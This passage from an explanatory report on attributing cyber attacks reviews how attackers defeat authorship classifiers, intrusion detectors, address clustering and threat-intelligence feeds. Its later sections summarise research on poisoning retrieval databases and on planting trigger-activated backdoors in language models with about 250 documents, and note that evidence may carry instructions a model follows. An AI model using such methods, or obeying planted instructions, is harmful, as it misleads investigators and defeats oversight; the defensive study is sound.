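Training a classifier to ignore superficial changes helped only slightly in tests by Dipongkor and colleagues. They tested two versions of ContraBERT, which was trained to treat programs as equivalent if they differed only in names, the order of statements or unused code. GPT-4's rewrites fooled the two versions in 15.7% and 16.6% of cases, compared with 17.8% and 17.9% for the models they were based on. This gain did not hold up against an attack that used the classifiers' internal workings to choose new variable names. That attack succeeded in 67% to 80% of cases against five models, including both versions of ContraBERT, while GPT-4 succeeded in only 18% to 25% when it renamed variables without that knowledge.

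Investigators therefore have good reason to keep their classifier secret, although secrecy is not enough. Quiring and colleagues also practised on a substitute classifier trained on different files by the same programmers. Their imitations then fooled the real classifier in 52% of attempts, down from 77% when they practised on it directly. The real classifier had less training data in this test, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

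Features that are hard to change should help more. Simko and colleagues suggest looking at a programmer's choice of algorithm, which their forgers rarely altered. But the forgers could fool the classifier without changing the algorithm, so the study doesn't show how hard that would have been. Dipongkor's team found that classifiers using many kinds of feature were generally harder to fool than those using a few, because each rewrite affected only some of the features. This advantage would probably shrink if an attacker made several changes at once.

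A classifier should also be able to answer that none of the candidates wrote the code. Choi and colleagues gave the models samples by a few candidates and allowed that answer. When someone else had written the Java program in question, GPT-4o still named a candidate in 82 to 91 of 100 cases, and Gemini did so in 33 to 57. When the author was on the list, GPT-4o picked the right candidate at least 98 times in 100. A name from GPT-4o was therefore almost no evidence that the author was on the list, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.2.

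To search a list of 500 programmers, the same researchers ran a tournament in which the model picked the closest match from each small group and the winners advanced. This method identified the right programmer about 65% of the time, but it always produces a name, even when the right programmer is not on the list.

Warning people about forgeries helps them notice more of them, but also makes them misjudge more genuine code. Simko's team gave 21 other programmers a mixture of genuine and forged code. At first, the forgeries fooled them 57% of the time. After a warning, this fell to 24%, but their accuracy on genuine code fell from 93% to 76%. On these figures, the warning improves overall accuracy only if more than about a third of the samples are forgeries. An investigator may still prefer to be warned when forgeries are rarer, because accusing an innocent programmer does more harm than leaving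 a case open.

Choi and colleagues added a similar warning to their prompts. It raised GPT-4o's best accuracy against Quiring's alterations from 65.5% to 70%, but did not consistently help against RoPGen.

### What a match is worth

A rough calculation from the laboratory results assumes that the classifier was trained on the true author's code and that its ordinary errors are spread evenly across the other authors. The last row of the table also assumes that one in ten other attackers tries to imitate the suspect and succeeds as often as the researchers did.

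| | Source code, 204 authors | Binary, 100 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if the suspect wrote the code | 90% | 82% |
| Chance of a match by coincidence | 0.05% | 0.18% |
| Chance that an attempted imitation succeeds | 77% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio without imitation | about 1,900 | about 450 |
| Likelihood ratio with imitation | about 12 | about 52 |

The possibility of imitation makes the source-code match weaker evidence than the binary match, though it would otherwise look stronger, because source code is much easier to forge. Investigators should not use either ratio in a real case. Programmers who trained together or follow the same house rules write alike, so the classifier is more likely to confuse them, and the true author may be someone it has never seen. The 14% also comes from an attack that could not change control flow, so a more capable forger would lower the ratio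 for binaries. Short programs are even weaker evidence. Dipongkor's team found that snippets of fewer than 200 tokens (the words and symbols into which a model splits code) contained too little style to work with.

The absence of a match is even weaker evidence than a match. Automated evasion succeeded in 96% to 99% of attempts, so investigators should not clear a suspect because his code doesn't match if he had reason to disguise it.

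A style match is most useful as a lead. It can suggest whose other programs to examine, or which two attacks may share a programmer. Investigators can then look for evidence that an imitator could not have copied from the code. The analysts who attributed the 2020 SolarWinds attack to APT29 had found similarities to the group's earlier malware, but these alone would not have justified naming the group. Rani and colleagues recount that the analysts also considered the control servers, the months of undetected access and the choice of victims.

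## Recovering the attack from noise and disguised activity

Before investigators can compare an attack with a group's profile, they have to decide which events on a network were part of the attack. A computer can record millions of events in a few days, so software usually makes the first selection. An attacker can mimic ordinary activity so that the software leaves his actions out. He can also use noise injection, adding harmless actions or data that the software mistakes for part of the attack. Noise here means misleading events in the records of the attack itself, not a flood of false reports or more evidence than a language model can read at once.

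Disguised activity and noise can each weaken a correct match, even if the attacker forges no clues and copies no other group. Suppose an attack uses ten techniques, eight of them typical of group A. If the software misclassifies five of those eight as routine administration, it counts only five techniques, three of which fit A, and the match falls from 80% to 60%. If it identifies all ten but also counts ten harmless actions that A rarely uses as part of the attack, only eight of 20 fit, and the match falls to 40%.

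### Noise that teaches the wrong pattern

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked Polygraph, a program that wrote the signatures, or patterns, that firewalls use to recognise worms. Some worms change most of their code with every copy, but a few bytes must stay the same for the break-in to work. Polygraph looked for these bytes by comparing samples of suspicious network traffic. According to its designers, it still worked when 80% of the samples were harmless traffic collected by mistake.

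Perdisci's team simulated a worm that sent a fake along with each copy of itself. The fake looked just as suspicious but lacked the bytes needed for the break-in. This made half of Polygraph's samples noise, well below the level it was supposed to tolerate.

The simplest kind of learner keeps only the bytes that appear in all its samples, so a single fake without the essential bytes makes it discard them. A better learner scores each string by how much more often it appears in suspicious traffic than in normal traffic. In this invented example, half the samples are fakes that contain the name of a common browser, and the score is the natural logarithm of the string's frequency in suspicious traffic divided by its frequency in normal traffic.

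| String | Share of suspicious samples | Share of normal traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes needed for the break-in | 50% | 0.01% | 8.5 |
| Name of a common browser | 50% | 10% | 1.6 |

The essential bytes still score much higher. But suppose the fakes contain the browser's name as six overlapping fragments, each about as common in normal traffic as the full name. The learner counts them as six separate clues with a combined score of about 9.7, so an ordinary request from that browser scores higher than the worm. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm will also flag a tenth of normal traffic.

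Something very similar happened in one of the team's tests. The strictest threshold that still caught every copy of the worm flagged 11.7% of normal traffic, and anything stricter missed every copy.

Polygraph also produced two other kinds of signature. To make them, it first grouped similar samples to separate the worm from the noise. The fakes defeated this step because each one had more in common with its own copy of the worm than two copies had with each other. With one fake per copy, the attack ruined all three kinds of signature in 44% of runs in one set of tests and 20% in another, which used different harmless text. With two fakes per copy, it did so in 62% and 85% of runs, respectively. The team had rebuilt Polygraph from its published description because the software was not public.

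Polygraph could tolerate accidental noise because random errors rarely match, but an attacker can deliberately introduce errors that do. Software that learns a group's profile from past attacks has the same weakness, so a group that added one harmless habit to all its attacks might get other people's incidents attributed to it, or make its own harder to recognise.

### Provenance graphs and mimicry

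On a single computer, investigators can use a provenance graph, a record of how processes, files and network connections gave rise to one another. In an attack staged for DARPA, the US military's research agency, Firefox connected to a malicious advertising server, which planted code in the browser. The code started a new program with full control of the machine, and that program contacted the attacker's server. An investigator who finds any one of these events can follow the graph's links back to the break-in and forward to the damage.

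Detectors learn what normal graphs look like and flag deviations. Because graphs differ greatly in size, many detectors cut each graph into small pieces and reduce the pieces to a fixed-length list of numbers, which they compare with lists from normal activity. This discards much of the history that links the pieces.

Wagner and Soto introduced mimicry in 2002, before these detectors existed, in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. Detectors at the time examined short sequences of a program's requests to the operating system, and an intruder could make an attack's sequence look normal by inserting requests that had no effect.

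In 2023, *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, by Goyal, Han and colleagues, showed that graphs had not solved the problem. The researchers added ordinary activity to 100 recordings of a browser attack, without removing or changing any of the attack's own actions, and all five detectors missed all 100. They got the same result when they tried three of the detectors on the DARPA attack. The table shows roughly how many actions they had to add.

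| Detector | What its summary contains | Browser attack | DARPA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | All pieces, weighted equally | 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | The relative frequency of each kind of piece | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | The 20 most unusual paths | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Adding this many actions is less conspicuous than it sounds, because a normal recording in the browser data contained about 295,000 actions, and 80,000 was under 2% of the activity in the DARPA data. StreamSpot also missed the browser attack after only 40,000 additions when the researchers chose them by the method they had used against Unicorn.

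StreamSpot and Unicorn failed because they summarize the graph as a whole, so the malicious part counts for less as the harmless part grows. ProvDetector failed because its summary has only 20 places, and the researchers filled most of them with copies of one unusual but harmless path. All three also examine only a limited number of links from each item, so activity that began with the break-in can appear unrelated to it, even though the full graph contains the connection.

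In most of these tests, the attacker could read the computer's logs and copy its normal behaviour exactly. The researchers also ran a live attack in which the attacker knew only that the victim used Firefox, and imitated normal use by visiting popular websites. None of the three detectors in the table raised an alarm, although some of the decoy visits were among the paths that ProvDetector rated most unusual.

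The experiment measured detection, not attribution. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the same additions would confuse software that reconstructs an attack by separating malicious events from benign ones, but they did not test this. Because they only added events, the attack's real traces were still in the log. An investigator who learns of the break-in some other way, such as from a suspicious connection elsewhere on the network, can still follow those traces by hand.

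### Newer detectors and their scores

Goyal and colleagues suggested that detectors might resist mimicry better if they judged each file or process separately. *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies* (Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, 2026) tested four such detectors by giving each malicious item some of the ordinary connections of a similar harmless one. The detectors' recall fell by 59 percentage points on average, usually with little change in false alarms. When the simulated attacker did not know which detector was in use, recall fell by 20 to 53 points, depending on the detector.

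The average combines very different results from two collections of test data. On the older one, E3, the four detectors lost between 73 and 98 points. On the other, OpTC, three of them lost only 6 to 14, but those three had little useful performance to lose. Before anyone tried to deceive them, ThreaTrace and Magic were already flagging 64% and 44% of the harmless items, and Flash had found only 29% of the attack.

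Carelessly added noise can even help investigators. When Nasr and colleagues connected malicious items to randomly chosen harmless ones, Flash's recall rose by 13 points on average, because the random connections themselves looked abnormal.

Some newer designs aim to do better. Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *MirGuard* that earlier research discussed attackers' manipulation of the graph without fully solving the problem, and they designed a detector to withstand it. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give each item separate scores for its attributes, its place in the graph and its interactions, then combine the scores by voting. On average across six DARPA recordings, their detector found 24.8 malicious items and raised 6.2 false alarms, while the next best found 7.2 and raised 136.5. Nasr and colleagues did not test either design.

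High scores for such detectors need careful reading. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examined a result in which ThreaTrace had a precision of 0.938. Only seven of ThreaTrace's 994 alarms were for items labelled as part of the attack, but the scoring rule gave credit for attack items near an alarm, so it counted 12,847 successes.

That rule is defensible if the alarm only has to show an analyst where to look, but it is misleading for attribution. A system that took all 994 flagged items as evidence would mostly be matching unrelated activity to known groups. The labels may be incomplete, so some of the other 987 items could belong to the attack, but probably not most. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) also found that a detector can have high precision and still recover the attack's individual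 items poorly. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* re-tested eight leading detectors and concluded that they were not yet practical to deploy.

### Payments that join unrelated people

Investigators who trace a ransom have a similar problem, because they must decide which Bitcoin addresses belong to the attacker. Anyone can create new addresses, and nothing in an address identifies its owner. The most widely used rule for grouping addresses, the common-input rule, assumes that all the addresses funding one payment have the same owner. This is usually reasonable, since whoever makes the payment needs the secret key for each address.

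The rule fails when people pay jointly. In a CoinJoin, several users combine their payments into one transaction, and each authorises only their own part. Suppose investigators have correctly grouped 40 addresses as a ransomware gang's. The gang then joins a payment with four strangers, each of whom has ten addresses that are already grouped together. The rule merges all 80 addresses, so half of those attributed to the gang belong to other people. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that such errors can lead to false convictions and missed ones.

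Researchers don't know the rule's error rate well, because they rarely know who owns an address. In 2015 a software flaw exposed 37,585 wallets, which a researcher named Nick used to test the rule. It found more than 69% of their addresses, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016). That figure doesn't measure how often the rule wrongly groups addresses that belong to different owners.

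*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) reports both kinds of error for some other rules for guessing which address receives the change from a payment. A rule that compares a technical setting called locktime had a true positive rate of 31% and a false positive rate of 0.3%. Another, based on the number of outputs, had a slightly lower true positive rate and a false positive rate of 12.9%.

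If the rule had an independent 0.3% chance of making a false link at each of 1,000 payments, the chance of at least one false link would be about 95%. A single false link can merge two large groups.

*Analysis of Input-Output Mappings in Coinjoin Transactions with Arbitrary Values* (2025) notes that most researchers have detected joint payments and left them out. In *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026) instead look for suspicious merges inside existing groups of addresses. Their software learns to place addresses with similar transaction patterns close together, then flags any merge between addresses that are too far apart. A strict distance limit separates more addresses that belong to different owners, but it also splits some that belong to the same owner. The software learns from groups that the usual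 rules produced, so it may learn some of those rules' mistakes.

### Keeping the evidence separate

Goyal et al., Nasr et al. and Yang et al. all assume that the attacker cannot alter the logs. Investigators have to ensure this, for instance by immediately sending records to a separate machine that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. Otherwise an intruder can delete the traces of the attack and does not need mimicry.

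Protected logs still contain whatever noise the attacker generated, so investigators also need records from different vantage points. Network traffic alone was not enough to distinguish Perdisci's worm from its fakes, but activity on the target computer was, because only the worm could break in. Perdisci and colleagues recommended combining network sensors with sensors on individual computers.

The errors investigators get depend on how they combine the sensors. The next table assumes 100 attack events among 100,000 harmless ones, and two sensors that each detect 80% of the attack events and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. It also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent.

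| Events the investigator accepts | Attack events found | Harmless events included |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one particular sensor | 80 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by either sensor | 96 | 1,990 |
| Flagged by both sensors | 64 | 10 |

For attribution, it usually makes sense to begin with the events that both sensors flagged, because otherwise nearly 2,000 harmless events would swamp the comparison with known groups. This leaves out more than a third of the attack, possibly including its most distinctive part. Two detectors that read the same log do not provide the same protection as these two sensors, because one deception can fool both. Goyal and colleagues combined their methods to hide the DARPA attack from StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector at the same time.

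Investigators can then add the doubtful events and see whether the answer changes. Assume again that a group is three times as likely to use a technique in its profile as one outside it. If the well-supported events include four techniques found only in A's profile and two found only in B's, the odds favour A by 3⁴ ÷ 3², or 9 to 1. Suppose the doubtful events add one more for A and four more for B. The odds now favour B by 3 to 1, but B's lead depends entirely on events that may be noise. Investigators should examine those events before they name anyone, rather than discard them, since some of B's real traces may be among them.

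The line between well-supported and doubtful events can shift with a detector's alarm threshold. When Moon and colleagues set one detector's threshold using a smaller sample of normal activity, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and the attack were the same. Repeating the attribution with several thresholds would show whether the result depends on that choice. Similarly, investigators tracing payments can group addresses twice, once with suspected joint payments and once without. Excluding joint payments avoids grouping strangers with the gang, but it also loses any of the gang's addresses that can be linked to it only through those payments.

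Limiting how much any one source can contribute makes effective noise harder to create. If ProvDetector had counted identical paths once, an attacker would have needed many different unusual paths instead of copies of one. Polygraph could have stopped counting overlapping fragments as separate clues, although Perdisci and colleagues thought an attacker might still succeed with several unrelated strings. Such limits can also discard real evidence. Hundreds of identical login attempts may be an attacker guessing passwords, and counting them once would make them look like a mistyped password.

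Limits on the total number of alerts are riskier, because an attacker can trigger enough alerts to reach the limit. In one of Moon's tests, a limit of ten discarded both alerts that pointed to the attack, because earlier alerts had filled the queue. A higher limit recovered them but gave analysts more false alarms to check. On another computer, a limit of ten preserved the alerts for both attacks, while a limit of five lost both. Investigators can reduce the danger by setting a separate alert limit for each process or machine and saving any alerts over the limit to check if the first explanation fails.

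## Vetting reports and feeds for false threat intelligence

Most of what investigators know about hacking groups comes from other people's reports, news articles, social media posts, malware samples and lists of suspicious addresses. An attacker who adds false threat intelligence to this material can influence an attribution without touching the evidence in the case. Others may later repeat the false claim in their own reports, making it look confirmed.

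### How a false claim spreads

In an invented example, someone writes on a forum that group B has started using a certain control server. A program that collects security news picks up the post, and a classifier labels it relevant. Another program extracts the claim and adds it to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as "group B uses this server". Months later, an investigator finds that an attack used the server. A language model searches the database and names B, and the investigator publishes a report that says so. The collecting program then picks up that report too. The database now has two sources for the link, but both trace back to the forum post.

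*NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a survey by Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues (2023), describes threat intelligence as a cycle that includes collection, analysis, dissemination and feedback. One organisation collects what another disseminates, so errors can spread between them.

Something similar already happens with claims about stolen data. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) describes how people on web forums repeatedly announce major breaches or sell "fresh" data that turns out to be fake or old. News outlets and threat intelligence feeds often repeat these claims before anyone has checked them. Organisations rarely disclose that an attacker has poisoned a threat intelligence platform, so nobody knows how common this poisoning is.

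False entries can also arise by mistake, without an attacker. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a language model reported a commit ID, which identifies a saved version of some source code, as the hash of a malicious file. Once a feed contains that "hash", other feeds can copy it.

### Fake reports and the software that reads them

Language models could already write convincing false threat intelligence by 2021. For *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They then gave it the opening of a genuine text and had it write the rest. One fake began by correctly describing APT41 as a state-sponsored espionage group, but then said the group, which is Chinese, was Russian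 and based in Moscow.

Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience tried to tell the fakes from genuine texts. Each judged 28 fake and 28 genuine texts and was not allowed to look anything up.

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 | 74 |
| Fake texts | 220 | 60 |

The professionals were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The test was harder than real work, where an analyst could have checked APT41's nationality with a search engine in seconds. The fakes they recognised contained more language errors than the ones they missed. Today's models make few such errors, so this clue has largely disappeared.

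Ranade and colleagues also gave a fake sentence about the 2020 SolarWinds attack to software that builds a knowledge graph. The software extracted two false facts about the attackers' methods, including that they relied on a user clicking an icon. When the researchers queried the graph for the attackers' methods, two of the four results were false. When they searched it for attacks that involved clicking an icon, it returned SolarWinds. Investigators often search this way, from a method to whoever used it. The software had no step for checking new facts against other sources. The demonstration used only one example, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

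Many systems filter posts before extracting information from them, but usually only for relevance. Shafee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 11,074 genuine security tweets to keep the style and vocabulary but no longer describe a threat. Three analysts removed 1,340 rewrites that didn't look like security texts. A specialised classifier accepted 97% of the rest as security news. General-purpose models did better, but GPT-4o still accepted 75% and GPT-5-mini 68%.

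Even if they worked perfectly, these relevance filters would not stop a false accusation, because a post that blames the wrong group for an attack is still about security.

The researchers also tested flooding, in which an attacker sends so many texts that analysts can't find the important ones. They used GPT-3.5 to write ten paraphrases of each genuine tweet, and the specialised classifier accepted 88% of the 110,740 paraphrases. They didn't measure how much this would slow analysts down. For attribution, the greater danger may be that one person's observation looks like eleven separate reports.

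Many systems retrain on alerts that analysts have confirmed, so in their poisoning test the researchers took the 9,402 fakes that the classifier had misclassified, labelled them as genuine security news and added them to its training data in seven rounds. The classifier's F1 score was 0.93 after the first 500 fakes and still 0.90 after 4,500, but fell to 0.57 after all 9,402, when it recognised only 49% of real security texts.

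A real attacker would find this difficult, because by the last round nearly half of the texts labelled as security news were fakes. The test also assumed that analysts would confirm every fake as a genuine alert, but the three analysts in the experiment had only judged whether texts they knew to be fake looked realistic.

### Polluted sample repositories and blocklists

AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had turned one sample into many variants with a tool that automatically rewrites code. Within a short time, the variants appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many security products and shares the results. The variants' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time.

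According to MITRE's record of the case, copied in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, several security vendors assigned the files to the ransomware family even though most of the files wouldn't run. The record cites only McAfee's own report and gives no motive, so it is hard to tell how much damage the files did.

Attribution software may use ransomware family labels as evidence, even though a family is not the same as a group. If hundreds of variants of one file enter the software's training data, that file's quirks will look typical of its supposed author. Investigators can reduce this effect by counting near-identical files once and checking whether each sample runs. A sample that doesn't run may be a damaged upload rather than a fake, but either way it shouldn't be used to define a group's habits.

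Attackers can also cause honest people to report the wrong culprit. Tor is a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides its users' internet addresses. In October 2024, someone sent large numbers of connection requests across the internet and forged the sender addresses to be those of Tor relays. Osservatorio Nessuno's *censorship attack against the tor network* (2024) explains that the attacker targeted decoy computers and networks that report suspicious traffic, sometimes automatically. The resulting complaints went to the companies hosting the relays. The Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* concludes that the attacker probably wanted to get the relays onto blocklists.

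Some relays went offline as a result, according to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*. The Tor Project later said the disruption had been minimal and that the security company GreyNoise had helped find the source of the forged packets and shut it down.

The complaints came from separate networks that had all received the suspicious requests, so checking whether the networks had copied one another's complaints would not have exposed the deception. The evidence itself was weak because anyone can forge the sender's address on a connection request. But replies go to the forged address, so the attacker normally can't complete the connection. A feed that listed only addresses that had completed a connection would probably have left out the relays.

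### Poisoning a database or a model's training

False intelligence in a database affects a language model's answer only when a search retrieves it, but one document can be enough to mislead the model. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) invented an internet domain for a future malware campaign and a blog post declaring it harmless. Nobody else had written about the domain, so the post was the closest match when a user asked about it, and the model answered that the domain was benign.

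An attacker can instead poison the data a model learns from. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines this as altering the data or its labels to create a weakness that may be hard to detect and that a particular input later activates. Investigators can't find such a weakness by checking the sources an answer cites, because the false data has become part of the model.

Surprisingly few documents can create a backdoor in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

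The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, but this didn't protect them. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

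The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in other tests. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present.

The results don't show that 250 false reports could make a model identify Lazarus as Russian. A false claim about Lazarus would compete with many genuine texts in the training data, unlike a made-up trigger, which has little or no competition there. A group that few people have written about might be easier to misrepresent, but the researchers didn't test any false facts.

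An attacker might also try to train a model to name a certain group whenever it sees a rare string, then put that string in malware. Souly and colleagues tested something closer to this, but left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether a trigger planted early in training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger.

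An attacker who wants to influence one investigation will usually find it easier to plant a false report in a threat intelligence database than to poison a model's training data. The report can take effect as soon as the database includes it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains and releases a new model.

### Five reports from one source

Investigators can trace each report back to the observation behind it so they don't mistake repetition for confirmation. For example, they could do this if five reports blamed group A for an attack.

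| Report | Source of the claim | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security company's blog | Malware from one victim | Yes |
| News article | The blog | No |
| Second company's report | The news article | No |
| Shared feed | Indicators from the blog | No |
| AI-written profile of group A | The news article and the second company's report | No |

Suppose a company that examines malware like this names A in 60% of the attacks A carried out and in 15% of attacks by others. A report from the company naming A then has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 15, or 4. The investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9 that A was responsible.

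If the investigator treats all five reports as independent, the combined ratio is 4⁵, or 1,024, and the probability that A was responsible rises from 10% to about 99%. But the other four publishers would have repeated the blog's claim whether or not it was right, so their reports each have a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is therefore 4, and the probability rises to about 31%.

A report that repeats a claim may also add new evidence. If the second company had examined malware from one of its own customers, and its finding had an independent ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 12 and the probability about 57%. The two findings would not be independent if the same planted string had misled both companies.

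Publishers don't always name their sources, but shared mistakes can show that two feeds have a common one. Two analysts are unlikely to independently mistake the same commit ID for a file hash, so feeds that both contain this error probably got it from the same place. Long lists of identical indicators are also suspicious, since the two commercial services compared in *A different cup of TI?* shared very few. If two feeds agree almost completely, one has probably copied the other, or both have copied a third.

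Software can look for these overlaps, but it should compare claims and indicators as well as wording, because a language model can easily paraphrase a report. Each database entry should keep its publisher, author, date and original source, and AI-written summaries should never count as separate sources. If a publisher withdraws a claim, as Microsoft did within days of linking Olympic Destroyer to a leaked exploit, investigators can use these records to find and correct every entry that depended on it.

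### Scoring the credibility of posts

Tracing a claim to its origin doesn't show whether the origin is reliable. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, tried to estimate the reliability of Reddit posts automatically. Graduate students labelled a sample of posts as credible or not, using trusted news sites and vulnerability records. The researchers kept the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed closely enough.

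Their system turns the security terms in a post into a list of numbers and measures how far this list is from the average credible post and the average non-credible one:

reputation score = 1 − distance from credible ÷ (distance from credible + distance from non-credible)

One post claimed that an exploit for a website plug-in "just works". It was 0.00697 from the average for credible posts and 0.02646 from the average for non-credible ones, which gave it a score of 0.79. The post therefore resembled credible ones, but nobody had tested the exploit.

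A separate classifier uses the post's length, age and votes, the reputation of any website it links to, and the record of the person who wrote it. The system takes a weighted average of the two models' predictions and accepts the post if the result is above 0.6.

On a test set with about equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts, the system was right 71.5% of the time. It accepted 26% of the non-credible posts and rejected 31% of the credible ones. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 posts were false, the system would accept 26 of them and about 624 of the 900 genuine ones. The share of false posts would fall from 10% to 4%, but investigators would lose about 276 genuine posts. The system might do worse in practice, because the researchers left out posts that the students disagreed about.

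A patient attacker could also earn a good score by linking to reputable websites, writing long posts and maintaining an active posting history, all of which were among the best signs of credibility.

### AuthRank

Jia and colleagues judge a report by how much support it has from other documents. Their method, AuthRank, adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports rarely link to one another, so a language model compares pairs of similar documents and scores each pair from 0 to 1 for how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. If the later one continues the discussion, AuthRank adds a citation from it to the earlier one, weighted by the score.

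The basic score for a document is:

score = (1 − 0.85) ÷ *n* + 0.85 × (support from citing documents)

Here *n* is the number of documents in the collection. Each document contributes its score to the documents it cites, divided according to the weights of the citations. A citation from a well-supported report therefore counts for more than one from an unknown blog.

Once a document passes a chosen age, AuthRank then lowers its score each month by 1% of its original value, so that old reports don't crowd out new ones. It also adds the average score of the author's earlier documents, which gives an established author's new report a higher starting score. Finally, it rescales all scores to between 0 and 1.

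When a user asks a question, the system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, choosing those most similar to the question. It keeps the half with the highest AuthRank scores and passes them, with their scores, to a language model instructed to take the scores into account.

The first test used MS MARCO, a public set of questions and answers, with one to five poisoned documents per question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. The data had no authors or dates, so the test covered only the citation score.

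For threat intelligence, the researchers used about 300 excerpts from company reports, news and reference sites. They asked five questions about known groups and planted ten false passages for each question. Cozy Bear is another name for APT29, and Fancy Bear for APT28.

| Question | False answer | Score of best genuine source | Score of best fake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's affiliation | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
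| What kind of organisation Fancy Bear is | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus's targets | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| Scattered Spider's purpose | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| Meaning of "Scattered Spider" | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

For Cozy Bear, the search returned only one genuine article and several fakes, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. In the Scattered Spider case that went unanswered, the search had returned only fakes. AuthRank also changed the answer about the invented domain from "benign" to "unknown". The attacker's post scored only 0.05, and a less relevant but genuine document replaced it at the top of the list.

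These results are promising, but five questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Jia and colleagues also don't report how the model answered the questions without AuthRank. The model may already have learned in training that Cozy Bear is Russian, in which case the scores may have contributed little to its answers.

AuthRank can also count copies of a report as support for it. If five later articles repeat a report and cite only that report, and nobody cites those articles, the report's score before the adjustments is 5.25 times (1 + 5 × 0.85) that of a document nobody cites. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a false report and then several articles that build on it. Jia and colleagues recognise this danger, but they assumed in their tests that the attacker didn't know about the scoring. Grouping copied reports before calculating the scores would help, although an attacker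 could still invent sources that appear independent.

### Trusted sources and unknown reporters

Even a trustworthy source can publish something false. In April 2013, a hacked Associated Press account on Twitter announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Khurana and colleagues recount that the Dow Jones share index fell 145 points in two minutes. A system that scored sources by reputation would probably have accepted the tweet.

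Wikipedia was the best genuine source for two of the five questions in the AuthRank test, although anyone can edit it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text. Attackers can also build reputations of their own. Ranade and colleagues report that in January 2021 Google found that government-backed attackers had set up fake accounts and blogs with posts about exploits to target security researchers.

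Relying only on established sources also has a drawback, because new information often appears elsewhere first. Shafee and colleagues cite research in which tweets about a flaw appeared up to 148 days before the official US vulnerability database disclosed it. AuthRank gives a low score to a new report from an author it has no record of, and its developers haven't measured how often it suppresses correct reports. "Unknown" was a good answer about the attacker's domain. But if a newcomer had correctly warned that the domain was malicious, AuthRank might have suppressed that warning too.

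Investigators can limit this harm by checking low-scoring reports more carefully instead of deleting them. A newcomer can publish the malware sample or log behind a claim, as CERT Polska did with its samples from the attack in Poland. Others can then test the claim without having to trust the newcomer. An unsupported claim can stay in the database as a lead, but the system should not count it as evidence against a group.

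Investigators need to check even high-scoring sources when an attribution depends on them. To find out whether it does, they can remove one source and every report derived from it, then run the attribution again. If the result is no longer the same group, the attribution depends on that source, even if many other reports repeat its claim.

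## Protecting the model from misleading text in reports and evidence

Checking where a report came from doesn't help if someone altered its text before the model read it. The evidence in a case is even less trustworthy, because the attacker wrote part of it. Misleading text can contain a false statement, such as that group B operated a certain server, which a human analyst might also believe. It can also contain an instruction, such as to leave a file out of the findings, which a person would find strange but a language model may follow.

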